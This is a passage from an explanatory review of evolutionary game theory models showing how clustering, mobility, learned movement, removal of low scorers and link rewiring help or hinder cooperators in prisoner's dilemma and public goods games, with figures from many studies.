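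The threshold also does not show how much selection helps cooperators. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that the threshold alone is not enough to compare networks, so a lower one does not necessarily mean that a network is better for cooperation. The threshold also does not directly show whether a few cooperators can start to spread. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite an earlier model by van Baalen and Rand, in which some places are empty and cooperators can begin to increase if b/c exceeds k²/(k − 1). With four neighbours, b/c must exceed 5.33 instead of 4, although the difference is partly due to the different model.

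Computing power also limits exact calculations. Wang and colleagues report that these have reached only about 5,000 players on irregular networks, whereas a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000. They recommend using theory and simulation together. They also note that the pair approximation for the public goods game misses the effect of triangles, which change the exact result for that game but not the donation game's threshold.

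### Placing the first cooperators close together

Even if cooperators benefit from having cooperating neighbours, whether it helps to start them side by side depends on the copying rule.

Chen and colleagues worked out how weak selection acts on any starting arrangement on a regular network. Under birth-death copying, no arrangement gives cooperators a better chance of taking over than they would have if the game had no effect. Under death-birth copying, placing a second cooperator beside the first lowers the threshold, from 4 to 3.5 on a ring of six players, because the pair skips the stage at which a lone cooperator gives up payoff to help others and gets nothing back. Cooperators that all start at least three steps apart never have a lower threshold than a single cooperator.

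Adding cooperators can also make it harder for cooperation to spread. On some small networks, a single cooperator has a finite threshold, but certain arrangements of several cooperators have no finite threshold, so selection disfavors them however large the benefit. Placement matters less as the population grows, because the threshold approaches k for every arrangement. On a ring of 100, placing a second cooperator beside the first lowers the threshold only from 2.04 to 2.03.

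*Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation* (Xiao and Wu, 2019) separates the effect of placement from the effect of the game by giving two mutants on a ring a fixed fitness that doesn't depend on their neighbours. Under death-birth copying, starting next to each other helps mutants that are fitter than the rest and harms those that are less fit. Two mutants with a 10 per cent fitness advantage take over a ring of six 39.0 per cent of the time if they start adjacent and 38.2 per cent if they start apart. With a 10 per cent disadvantage, the figures are 27.4 and 28.2 per cent.

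When a mutant with no mutant neighbours dies, one of the two ordinary players beside it fills the place, whatever the mutants' fitness. But if a mutant dies beside another mutant, the survivor competes for the place, so fitness affects the result. Adjacent mutants therefore face more contests in which fitness matters, which helps them only if they are fitter.

When the two mutants started apart on the ring, their chance of taking over was lowest with a single ordinary player between them and rose slightly with distance. Under birth-death copying, their positions make no difference to that chance.

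## How players that move come to be sorted by strategy

In the models described so far, players stay in place, and clusters form because neighbours copy or replace one another. Players that can move may wander out of their clusters and mix the strategies again, or they may sort themselves into clusters without any copying. The outcome depends largely on whether a player's surroundings affect when and where it moves.

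Many of these models leave some lattice sites empty so that players can move. The network is then no longer regular, and some of the cooperators' lead comes from having more neighbours than defectors do.

### Random movement

The simplest case is movement that ignores both strategies and scores. In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon placed equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at random on a partly filled 100 by 100 lattice. The players played the weak game (T = 1.4) with up to four neighbours and then updated by copy-the-best. Each player then picked one of the four adjacent sites at random and, if it was empty, moved there with a fixed probability, called the mobility.

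There are good reasons to expect movement to help defectors. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) points out that moving players meet more partners, which makes the population closer to well-mixed, and that clusters of cooperators may break up as their members move away.

When few sites were occupied, movement destroyed cooperation. Small, isolated clusters of cooperators survived if nobody moved, because no defector could reach them, but even a little movement let defectors in. With 70 per cent of sites occupied, about 20 per cent of players cooperated if nobody moved. Slight mobility raised that share, but cooperators died out once mobility exceeded about 0.33.

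Slight mobility can help cooperators because wandering defectors sometimes end up beside a strong cluster of them and start cooperating. *Spatial social dilemmas*, a 2015 study of mobility and imitation, describes clusters absorbing defectors in this way, unless players move too much or are too thinly spread. For example, a defector that moves next to the straight side of a large cluster has one cooperating neighbour and scores 1.4. The cooperator facing it scores 3, so the defector switches to cooperation.

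Vainstein and colleagues also tried having players move after playing but before copying, which helped cooperators far more. With only 24 per cent of sites occupied, raising mobility changed the outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation. In one run, two cooperators took over a population of defectors.

The order of moving and copying matters because a cooperator that moves first can leave the defector that has just exploited it. Two adjacent cooperators score 1 each, and a defector beside one of them scores 1.4. If players copy first, the exploited cooperator becomes a defector. If they move first, it may end up next to defectors that scored 0, and they copy it. This advantage depends on players comparing scores with their new neighbors after earning them beside their old ones.

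In all of these runs, copying does the sorting. Random movement only changes which players get compared.

### Leaving poor surroundings

Movement alone can sort players by strategy if cooperation improves the local environment and players are more likely to leave a poor environment than a good one. Players don't need to know who made their environment good or bad. Pepper and Smuts (2000) call this mechanism environmental feedback in *A Mechanism for the Evolution of Altruism Among Non-kin*.

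Pepper and Smuts illustrate the process with foragers that differ in how much they eat. In the Computational Model Library's *Replication of ECEC model*, each plant holds up to 10 units of energy. Restrained foragers take half of what a plant holds, and unrestrained foragers take 99 per cent. Every forager burns 2 units per period and moves to the richest plant within reach. If no plant within reach would cover its needs, it moves to a random free place next to its current one.

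A restrained forager that feeds on a full plant leaves 5 units, the level at which the plant regrows fastest. An unrestrained forager leaves 0.1 units, and the plant then takes 18 periods to regrow enough to feed even another unrestrained forager. Both types therefore leave the places that unrestrained foragers have stripped and stay longer where restrained foragers feed.

Whether restrained foragers survive depends on how the plants are spaced. Where plants grow everywhere, unrestrained foragers drive out restrained ones because they get more from each plant and usually have another nearby. When plants grow in blocks of nine with six empty places between blocks, the restrained foragers survive and the others disappear. Foragers that have stripped their block must burn energy crossing bare ground. OpenABM's *The Evolution of Cooperation in an Ecological Context*, an adaptation that adds alarm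 calls, also finds that the outcome depends heavily on spatial structure.

Newborn foragers start as close as possible to their parents, so some of the grouping in the replication comes from families staying together. In Pepper's later, simple models of unrelated individuals, environmental feedback made those in the same place genetically similar, under some conditions about as similar as close relatives. Pepper also expects the feedback to favour whichever trait is already common, which would make it hard for restrained foragers to spread when they are rare.

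### Leaving after being cheated

Players can also decide whether to move based on how their partners behave. Vainstein and colleagues describe a rule studied by Aktipis, under which a cooperator walks away after a partner defects. Cooperators that follow this rule can invade a population of defectors and resist invasion by them.

In *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2011), exploited players on a square lattice tend to leave for unknown sites nearby. With short moves and strong selection, cooperation was stable over a wide range of conditions. Cooperation did better when players played more rounds between changes of strategy, presumably because cooperators then had time to get away before they copied a defector.

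Other triggers for leaving also help cooperators. *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013) reviews two lattice models. In one, a player's chance of leaving depends on how many neighbours defect. In the other, players leave when their payoff falls below the level they aspire to. Both rules helped cooperators most when the lattice was neither crowded nor nearly empty.

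Moving away from defectors may not be enough to separate cooperators from them. Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks*, modelled populations living in patches joined by routes. Defectors leave a patch at a constant rate, and cooperators leave after meeting a certain number of defections in a row. If the patches are too weakly connected, they all settle at the same mixture of cooperators and defectors, as if cooperators had not been selective. Above a sharp threshold of connectivity, cooperators become the majority in some patches and largely abandon the others.

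In the main example, cooperators leave after three defections in a row. If every route has a strength of 1, the uniform mixture is stable when no patch has more than seven routes and unstable when at least one patch has 15 or more.

Havens form more easily when cooperators tolerate more defections before leaving. The rate at which cooperators leave a patch is the defectors' share of the patch, raised to the power of the number of consecutive defections that makes them leave. Cooperators who leave after one defection leave a patch with 90 per cent defectors only 1.8 times as fast as a patch with 50 per cent. Those who wait for ten in a row leave it about 357 times as fast, so their departures are concentrated in the worst patches.

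Fahimipour and colleagues used the snowdrift game, in which S is larger than P, so cooperating is the better response to a defector. Both strategies can then coexist in every patch, and movement can destabilize the mixture. They prove that this instability cannot occur in the prisoner's dilemma, because no patch has a stable mixture in that game. Their threshold therefore does not apply to the models of Wu and colleagues or Aktipis.

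Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about tolerance. In the model, the population is divided into many groups, whose members play the public goods game. An offspring usually replaces a member of its parent's group but sometimes migrates and replaces a member of another group. The more defectors a group contains, the more likely its cooperators' offspring are to migrate.

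When four players interact at a time, cooperation in a well-mixed population needs b/c above 4. The threshold falls to 3.33 if cooperators' extra migration in response to defectors is proportional to the share of defectors. It rises to 4.11 if the extra migration is proportional to the cube of that share, which means cooperators tolerate many defectors before they respond. Both figures assume that migration is otherwise rare and that the extra migration carries the same weight as the cost of cooperating. When everyone migrates often, the threshold returns to 4.

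Kroumi explains the lower threshold by saying that cooperators escape from defectors and cluster together. The mathematics suggests a different cause, because the contribution of migration depends on whom the migrants displace. If migrants gained by receiving more help, the contribution would also depend on b, and it does not. An offspring that stays in a mostly cooperative group will probably replace a cooperator, so cooperators gain if it leaves. An offspring that leaves a mostly defecting group gives up the chance to replace a defector there. Tolerant cooperators migrate mainly from this second kind of group, so moving harms them. Kroumi's result is therefore mostly about cooperators competing with each other for places. Under weak selection, this competition shows up more clearly than any change in clustering.

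### Moving to better-paying sites

The rules for leaving do little to determine where a player goes. In *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (Helbing and Yu, 2009), a player first works out what it would score on each empty site within a certain range. It moves to the best of these sites if that would beat its present score, and otherwise stays. It then usually copies its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour did better.

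This rule separates the strategies, even though every player wants to be next to cooperators, because the attraction is mutual only between cooperators. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator that settles beside another cooperator gains 2 points, and so does its new neighbour, which then has more reason to stay. A defector that settles there gains 3 points, but its neighbour loses 1 and so has a reason to leave. Helbing and Yu express the difference by comparing the joint payoffs of the two pairs, 2R and T + S, which here are 4 and 2.

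In simulations that also included random changes of strategy, cooperators formed clusters with a few defectors at the edges when players could both move and copy strategies. With copying alone, few cooperators survived. With movement alone, groups formed but soon froze, and only the random changes altered the number of cooperators.

Helbing and Yu tested the clusters by putting one defector in the middle of a large group of cooperators. With copying alone, defection spread to the edge of the group. When players could also move, defection spread at first, but cooperators within reach of free space escaped and regrouped, and the large cluster broke into several smaller ones. The defectors ended up at the edges of the smaller clusters, where they often copied a more successful cooperator. Cooperators inside a cluster tended to have more neighbours, which raised their scores further.

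In the hardest test, every player began as a defector. In each step, a random 5 per cent of players moved to arbitrary empty sites and had their strategies reset, to defection 95 per cent of the time and to cooperation otherwise. These resets turned one defector in 400 into a cooperator per step, but nearly one cooperator in 20 into a defector. Defection prevailed for a very long time, until a large enough cluster of cooperators formed by chance and began to grow. Cooperators soon became the majority, which did not happen with copying alone.

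The rule is demanding because players must be able to try out distant sites before moving. That may be reasonable for people choosing a neighbourhood, and experiments have let people move on a grid, as in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Ichinose and colleagues object that cells, for example, can hardly tell whether their present location is good, let alone a place they have never been.

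### Sorting by the tendency to stay close

*Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (Joshi, Couzin and colleagues, 2017) models players who have almost none of this information. They know nothing about each other's strategies or payoffs. They move through open space, either under their own power, like fish or birds, or by drifting in a turbulent fluid, like some microbes.

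Each player inherits a strategy and, separately, a degree of cohesion, which is how strongly the player tends to stay close to whoever is nearby. Cohesion takes time or resources. An animal may have to look out for neighbours, for example, and a cell may have to produce something sticky. Mutation can change either trait, so cooperators don't have to be more cohesive than defectors.

Players that are close enough together form a group. Each cooperator loses c and provides a benefit of b, which the other members share equally. Most of the reported runs use b = 100 and c = 0.1. With these values, in a group of nine cooperators and one defector, each cooperator scores 88.8 and the defector scores 100, before subtracting the cost of cohesion. A cooperator on its own loses c and gets nothing.

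After playing, all players reproduce in proportion to their fitness and die, and their offspring land at random places. Clusters usually form because offspring stay near their parents, but here any assortment has to form again in every generation.

Players become sorted by strategy because strongly cohesive players gather in groups, while weakly cohesive ones are more often alone. If cooperators happen to be more cohesive on average, they are overrepresented in the groups, which makes r positive. In the simulations, r rose and fell with the difference in cohesion between the two strategies.

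Joshi and colleagues counted expected offspring and found that cooperators become more common when rb exceeds c. In the simulations, the change in cooperators' share from one generation to the next closely followed rb − c. The condition is enough here, unlike on a lattice, because everyone competes with the whole population for places in the next generation.

The sorting is temporary because defectors do best when they are as cohesive as cooperators, which lets them join the cooperators' groups. Defectors that are cohesive enough leave more offspring, which inherit their cohesion. The average cohesion of defectors therefore followed that of cooperators with a lag of about one generation. Over many generations, the difference between the two averaged zero.

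Joshi and colleagues also analysed a simpler version in which players are either cohesive or solitary. Within each type, selection reduces the share of cooperators at the same rate as in a well-mixed population, but cooperators can still increase overall.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 players are cohesive and 30 of them cooperate, while 45 of the 900 solitary players cooperate. The cohesive players then double to 200 because their groups do well, and the solitary players fall to 800. Even if the share of cooperators slips from 30 to 29 per cent among the cohesive players and from 5 to 4.9 per cent among the solitary ones, the total number of cooperators rises from 75 to 97. In this version, r is the share of cooperators who are cohesive minus the share of defectors who are cohesive, which starts at 0.40 − 0.08, or 0.32.

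This cannot go on forever, and the simplified model runs through a cycle of four phases:

- Nearly everyone is solitary, and a few mutants are both cohesive and cooperative.
- These mutants form successful groups, and cohesion spreads quickly, first among cooperators and then among defectors.
- Nearly everyone is cohesive, so cohesion no longer sorts anyone, and cooperators decline.
- Groups contain too few cooperators to be worth joining, and players lose their cohesion to save its cost.

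The last phase depends on cohesion reducing a player's payoff. If it didn't, defectors would remain cohesive and cooperators couldn't get away from them. In the self-propelled version of the full simulation, cooperators became more common when cohesion reduced payoffs more.

Cohesion starts to spread once the fraction of cooperators among cohesive players exceeds roughly

a / [b(g − 1)/g − c],

where a is the cost of cohesion and g is the average group size. Many of the full simulations set the cost parameter for cohesion at 2. With a = 2 and groups of ten, the formula gives about 0.02 when b = 100 and c = 0.1, so cohesion pays even if only one cohesive player in 45 cooperates. With b = 3 and c = 1, the fraction would have to exceed 1, so cohesion would never pay.

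In these runs, the benefit b is 1,000 times the cost c, so cooperators increase whenever r is above 0.001, compared with 0.33 when b = 3 and c = 1. Chance could easily push r above 0.001 in any one generation. Joshi and colleagues tested whether chance encounters alone could explain the result by fixing cohesion at zero, and cooperators then did much worse. They also found that cooperation declined as c rose. Their mechanism is real, but the runs at b = 100 and c = 0.1 are weak evidence about whether it could support cooperation when helping is costly.

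Cooperation evolved at movement speeds spanning several orders of magnitude. It failed mainly at the slowest and fastest speeds, where groups could not form.

### Cooperators on the move, with defectors behind

Defectors also do best beside cooperators, so they too benefit from joining any new group of cooperators. In Joshi and colleagues' model, defectors catch up by becoming more cohesive. They can also catch up by moving. Vainstein and colleagues mention two earlier models in which mobile defectors invade a population of retaliating players by moving on to new victims before anyone can retaliate.

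Ichinose and colleagues model players whose movement evolves along with their strategy. Many players can occupy the same site of a lattice, and those at the same site play one another. Each player is born at its parent's site and inherits, subject to mutation, a strategy, a rate of movement and preferences among the four directions.

Groups of cooperators grew and travelled across the lattice in a common direction, which differed from run to run. In one run, a group appeared around generation 931 and was moving down the lattice by generation 954. Defectors had appeared in the middle of the group by generation 976, and by generation 997 they had exploited nearly all the cooperators. The local population then collapsed, while another group was already forming elsewhere.

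Ichinose and colleagues call this chasing, although the defectors do not track anyone. A defector that arises by mutation inside a travelling group inherits the group's location and direction, so it keeps up without sensing where the cooperators are. Inheritance also holds the cooperators together, since relatives start at the same site and tend to move the same way. Offspring scatter in Joshi and colleagues' model, so this kind of grouping cannot form there.

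The cycle needs new mutants. When Ichinose and colleagues switched off mutation between strategies, none of the 100 runs produced a chase. Cooperators multiplied without limit in 89 runs, and the whole population died out in the other 11.

With mutation on, selection led players to move in a clear but imperfect common direction. When everyone had to move the same way, cooperators could not get away from defectors, and the population soon died out. When everyone moved at random, groups could not travel together, and extinction was more common than when direction could evolve.

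### Players that learn where to move

In recent models, players learn by trial and error whether moving benefits them. They use Q-learning, in which each player keeps a table that estimates the reward from each action in each situation. The player usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the table after each result.

In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) put such players on a partly filled lattice, where each had up to four neighbours, and gave them different sets of actions. Most comparisons used the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.4.

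When players could cooperate, defect or move at random, mobility made little difference. There was more cooperation at low densities because isolated players, who earned nothing whatever they did, picked strategies more or less at random, not because of clusters.

Movement became far more important when a single action, copying the best neighbour, replaced the choice between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation disappeared at almost every combination of density and mobility. It survived only when players moved slowly and occupied about 59 per cent of sites, roughly the density at which occupied sites first link up across the whole lattice. Players who chose to copy tended to be cooperators in clusters, while those who chose to move were mostly defectors, which invaded the clusters and did more damage the faster they could move.

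Giving players a third option, doing nothing, restored cooperation at some densities where it had vanished. Players who kept both their strategy and their place surrounded those who copied, so the copiers were less likely to see a successful defector. The players on the outside also benefited from belonging to a cooperative cluster. The effect of mobility therefore depends on what else players can do and on how crowded they are.

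In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied learned movement in a public goods game, not a prisoner's dilemma between pairs of players. Cooperators produce a resource that spreads between 64 patches arranged in a ring. All players consume it and suffer from crowding. The 448 cooperators and 192 defectors never change strategy. They learn only whether to stay, move left or move right. They can sense the resource level and the number of players in their own and adjacent patches, but not who cooperates.

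The clustering index is the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean. The index is about 1 when players are placed at random. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Who learns | Clustering of cooperators | Total payoff of all players |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 0.94 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 0.94 | 2,205 |
| Both | 7.9 | 1,977 |
| Cooperators only | 24.7 | 1,759 |

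Cooperators clustered because they learned to move towards richer patches. Each cooperator that joins a patch adds to its resource, which attracts more cooperators, much as in environmental feedback. When Zhang and Zhao removed the preference for richer patches from simplified versions of the learned rules, the clusters disappeared.

Clusters were weaker when defectors learned too, partly because the cooperators learned different habits. Cooperators that had trained alongside learning defectors reached an index of only 11.0, even when the defectors went back to moving at random. Longer training closed much of the gap, and late in a run eight times as long, the index averaged 20.3 when both learned and 24.9 when only cooperators did. The large difference in the table therefore reflects an early stage of learning.

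Because strategies are fixed, these clusters cannot increase the number of cooperators, but they change which strategy scores more. Under random movement, cooperators averaged 3.38 and defectors about 3.57, judging by the total payoff. When only cooperators learned, they averaged 3.23 and defectors about 1.62. Clustering gave cooperators better access to the resource, but crowding lowered their payoff by more than this access raised it. They outscored defectors only because the defectors, still moving at random, were mostly left in patches with little to consume.

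## How removing low scorers and changing links groups cooperators

In the models so far, players copied one another or moved, but they could not join the network, leave it or swap one partner for another. When they can, some players end up with more links than others, so the network does not stay regular.

Grouping still determines who meets whom. Let u again be the share of cooperators' links that lead to cooperators, and v the share of defectors' links that do. In the weak game, cooperators average u points per link and defectors average Tv. Each strategy's average score is its average per link times its average number of links, and that number may now differ between the two strategies. Cooperators can therefore score higher either because a larger share of their neighbours cooperate or because they have more neighbours.

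Suppose that T = 2, half the players cooperate, and cooperators average six links while defectors average two. Cooperators then hold three-quarters of all link ends. If the links are otherwise random, three-quarters of everyone's neighbours cooperate and r is zero. Cooperators still average 4.5 points and defectors 3.

Once links can change, cooperators can also be grouped together without grouping defectors. If a cooperator swaps a defecting neighbour for a cooperating one, the network gains a link between cooperators and the defector loses a link.

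### A network that grows and loses its low scorers

Miller and Knowles looked for the minimal conditions under which cooperation emerges on a network. Their model starts with three players, all linked to each other and either all cooperating or all defecting. In each generation, everyone plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours, then compares scores with one random neighbour. If the neighbour scored more, the player copies its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in scores divided by the largest possible difference, which is T times the number of links of the better-connected player. Ten newcomers then join, each with a random strategy and two links to existing players. After about 100 generations, the network has 1,000 players with an average of about four links each.

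Newcomers link to players at random in one version and favor high scorers in the other. The second rule comes from *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2008). A player's chance of receiving a link is proportional to 0.01 plus 0.99 times its score, so a player with 4 points is about 400 times as likely to receive a link as a player with 0 points.

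Miller and Knowles ran both versions with and without removal. With removal, the program deletes 25 players, 2.5 per cent of the population, whenever the network is full. It chooses each one by drawing ten players at random and taking the lowest scorer. If no scores are tied, about two-thirds of those removed come from the lowest-scoring tenth of the population and one in a thousand from the top half. The removed players' links disappear with them, and the network takes about three generations to grow back. A run of 2,000 generations includes roughly 16,000 removals.

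### Why founding defectors profit from newcomers

Without removal, when the founders cooperated, attaching newcomers to high scorers led to more cooperation than attaching them at random. When the founders defected, random attachment led to more cooperation as long as T was below 1.3.

Three cooperating founders score 2 each from one another. A newcomer that links to two of them scores 2 if it cooperates and 2T if it defects, so newcomers and founders start out fairly level. Three defecting founders score nothing until a cooperator arrives. Each of the two founders it links to then scores T, while the cooperator scores nothing and, under the copying rule, has a one in three chance of defecting in the next generation. A defector that links to two founders also scores nothing, so at first only the founders score.

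Attachment to high scorers prolongs this advantage. With T = 1.5, a founder with one cooperating neighbour is about 150 times as likely to receive the next link as a player with no points, so new cooperators keep arriving where defectors can exploit them. With random attachment, once the network has 100 players, a link goes to one of the founders only 3 per cent of the time. Cooperators can then link to each other in parts of the network that the founders don't reach.

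Poncela and colleagues describe the same trap, in which a newcomer links to a defecting hub (a player with far more links than most), eventually copies it, scores nothing and attracts no links. If the newcomer instead joins a group of cooperators and cooperates, it makes the group more attractive to later arrivals. At high T, the hubs were mostly defectors while the network was growing, and cooperators tended to have a middling number of links. After growth stopped and only copying continued, cooperators took over the hubs and became more common, unless T was above about 2.5, when they died out.

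### Why removal raises cooperation from either start

Removing low scorers increased cooperation under both kinds of attachment, and it no longer mattered much whether the founders cooperated or defected. Attachment to high scorers now led to more cooperation than random attachment.

Miller and Knowles explain this partly by noting that without removal, the links never change after generation 100, so a bad start can hold cooperation back for the rest of the run. Removal keeps the network changing, because each removed player makes room for a newcomer that links to other players and is as likely to cooperate as to defect. It mainly removes defectors surrounded by other defectors, who score zero. A cooperator surrounded by defectors also scores zero, but is likely to switch to defecting.

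Part of the gain in cooperators would occur even if players were removed at random. If a tenth of the players cooperate, removing 25 takes out two or three cooperators, while the 25 newcomers include twelve or thirteen, so the number of cooperators rises by about ten that round.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks* (Miller and Knowles, 2015), helps separate the two effects by comparing removal of the lowest scorers with random removal. Newcomers preferred to link to high scorers throughout, and each setting had 25 runs. With defecting founders, random removal led to more cooperation than no removal, but less than removing the lowest scorers. With cooperating founders, random removal led to less cooperation than no removal. Miller and Knowles attribute the gain from random removal to newcomers' preference for high scorers, though the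 steady supply of new cooperators probably contributed. Under either explanation, removing low scorers increases cooperation more than turnover alone does.

When founders were defectors and T = 2.2, defectors took over in all ten runs without removal of low scorers, but all ten runs became highly cooperative with removal. Removal also made random networks of 1,000 defectors cooperative, although this could take up to 20,000 generations. In several thousand runs, widespread cooperation never collapsed once it was established.

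Removing 2.5 or 5 per cent of players at a time worked best, because larger cuts risk taking out well-connected players with high scores. Removal can also reduce cooperation, since half the newcomers defect. When the founders were cooperators and T was below 1.6, there was more cooperation without removal.

### Grouping or unequal links

The networks in the 2015 experiment developed a few hubs and many players with few links, so the hubs could have caused the cooperation. The later model with random attachment tests this better. Its older players have more links, but very large hubs are rare, and removal did not widen the range in players' numbers of links. Random attachment with removal led to at least as much cooperation as attachment to high scorers without removal. Miller and Knowles argue from this that cooperation needs grouping but not highly unequal numbers of links.

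The evidence is better for the claim about unequal links. Cooperation clearly emerged without large hubs, but the networks were not regular, and combining removal with attachment to high scorers raised cooperation further. Each setting had only ten runs. Miller and Knowles reported how many links players had but not how often cooperators were linked to each other, so they inferred the grouping rather than measuring it.

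Santos and Pacheco emphasised unequal links in their 2005 study of scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a few have a great many. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* recounts that cooperation became the dominant behaviour across the whole range of payoffs they tried.

Unequal numbers of links can help cooperators form groups, because a cooperating hub's neighbours may copy it. If half of a hub's 20 neighbours cooperate, the hub scores 10 by cooperating and 10T by defecting. If all its neighbours then copy it, the cooperating hub's score rises to 20 and the defecting hub's falls to zero.

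This advantage has limits. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* repeated the experiment with different dynamics and found that the results depended strongly on them. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) conclude in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* that large networks need some inequality, but a moderate amount is best.

Kleineberg (2017) makes the most direct comparison in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*. He started with half the players cooperating and placed the cooperators either at random, mostly on hubs, or in a compact cluster. To form the cluster, he mapped each network onto a disc on which players at similar angles are more likely to be linked, then filled one sector with cooperators.

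On a map of internet connections, where links are very unevenly distributed, cooperation survived at some payoffs only if it started on the hubs. On a less uneven network of scientific coauthors, it survived at some payoffs only if it started in a compact cluster. In simulated networks, compact clusters failed when links were too unevenly distributed, perhaps because hubs have links all over the disc and so expose a cluster to defectors elsewhere.

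At the payoffs Kleineberg examined most closely, cooperation stayed low when it started in a group scattered around the disc, even though its members were connected to one another. In one small example, he counted 125 links between a group like this and defectors, compared with 53 for a compact cluster of the same size.

### Well-connected cooperators and defectors in their midst

Whether giving cooperators more links helps them depends on the network. Brask and Brask (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators*, simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks of 1,000 players with ten links each on average, and started the better-connected half as cooperators. This increased cooperation on scale-free networks but made almost no difference on ordinary random networks, where the number of links varies much less between players.

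On such a random network, the better-connected half of the nodes have about 12.5 links on average and the other half 7.5. Cooperators placed in the better-connected half therefore started with the higher average score whenever T was below about 1.67, but they ended up no more common than if they had started in random positions. As on regular networks, starting with a higher average score did not make cooperators spread.

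Brask and Brask then rewired the networks so that players were mostly linked to others with a similar number of links. The well-connected cooperators formed clusters joined to the rest of the network by narrow bridges. On the rewired random networks, the average final share of cooperators stayed above about 20 per cent for every T up to 2. Defectors spread quickly through one cluster but often took a long time to cross a bridge into the next.

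A bridge can hold defectors back by limiting how many cooperators they can exploit. Suppose everyone near the bridge has ten links. A defector whose only cooperating neighbour is across the bridge scores T, while that neighbour scores 9 if all its other neighbours cooperate. A defector inside the cluster scores 10T and the cooperators around it score at most 9, so it can convert them. If the cluster contains few triangles, each new defector also has about nine cooperating neighbours to exploit.

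Brask and Brask call such defectors "Trojan horses". When the researchers placed cooperators in well-connected positions with some randomness, a few defectors started inside the clusters and the benefit of the bridges disappeared. A few defectors inside a large cluster hardly change r, but they can determine whether the cluster survives.

### Dropping links to defectors

Players can also sort themselves without anyone joining or leaving if they can drop links to defectors. To do this, they need to know how their neighbours behaved, which the removal models do not require.

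Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, started from random regular networks of 1,000 players, half of them cooperators. Sometimes a player updates its strategy by pairwise copying, and sometimes a pair of linked players reconsiders the link:

- If both cooperate, they keep it.
- If one defects, the cooperator wants to replace the defector with one of the defector's other neighbours, while the defector wants to keep the link. The player with the higher score is more likely to get its way.
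- If both defect, both want a new neighbour. One of them keeps its end of the link and redirects the other end, and the higher scorer is again more likely to be the one that does.

As in the models where players move to sites where they score higher, only a link between two cooperators satisfies both players, so these links accumulate. In the main runs, scores had little influence on who won a dispute over a link. A cooperator 30 points behind a defector still won 46 per cent of the time.

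The outcome depended on how often players reconsidered links compared with strategies. With b = 2, c = 1 and 30 links per player, cooperators eliminated defectors if players updated links more than about four times as often as strategies. On a fixed regular network with 30 links per player, the death-birth rule would require b to be more than 30 times c. Players with more links needed faster link updates, because they had more links to correct.

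Everyone started with the same number of links, but inequality appeared as soon as links could change. It was greatest near the critical speed, where the few surviving cooperators attracted links from everyone else and became hubs. At higher speeds, more cooperators survived and shared the links, so inequality fell even as cooperation became universal.

Other rules for changing links have similar effects. *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi, 2008) models players who keep a running measure of the payoff from each link and tend to drop links with low values. Cooperators in this model gather in dense, stable clusters. *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, however, found that unselective linking made cooperators less likely to take over, while preferential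 linking could make them much more likely to take over than on a fixed network.

Defectors may also adapt. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) finds that when the willingness to cut bad links can itself evolve, cooperators and defectors enter an arms race over how quickly they change partners.

### When links adjust at once

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, analyse the extreme case in which links adjust immediately. Their mean-field model assumes a population so large that only the distribution of strategies matters. Each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of a link is the average of the two players' levels, so two full cooperators have a link of strength 1, a full cooperator and a defector have one of strength 1/2, and two defectors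 have none. Players gradually shift their levels towards those of others, more strongly towards those who score higher.

A threshold appears at b = 3c. If everyone cooperates at level m, a player who cooperates at level x earns

(x + m)/2 · (bm − cx)

from each of the others. Raising x strengthens the player's links but also increases what it pays. Starting from x = m, a small increase pays if b is more than 3c. With c = 1 and m = 0.5, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the payoff from 1 to 1.045 when b = 5, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.22 when b = 2.

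A population of full cooperators and full defectors also needs enough cooperators at the start. Cooperators outscore defectors if they make up more than c/(b − c) of the population, which is a quarter when b = 5 and c = 1. Russell and colleagues prove that the average level of cooperation then never falls, provided that b is at least 3c and defectors also make up at least c/(b − c) of the population. The minimum for defectors does not seem essential, because cooperators still outscore defectors without it.

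Everyone eventually settles on the same level, between the lowest and highest starting levels. Adding random changes lets players try levels outside that range. In the simulations, these changes moved the population towards cooperation when links adjusted, and towards defection when every link had the same fixed strength.

Russell and colleagues call these networks assortative, but r is negative when full cooperators meet full defectors. Defectors have no links to each other, so all their interactions are with cooperators. If there are equal numbers of each type, two-thirds of cooperators' interactions are with other cooperators, so r is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Cooperators can still outscore defectors because they have three times as many interactions in total and twice as many with cooperators. This would be impossible on a regular network.

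## What experiments with people and microbes found about clusters of cooperators

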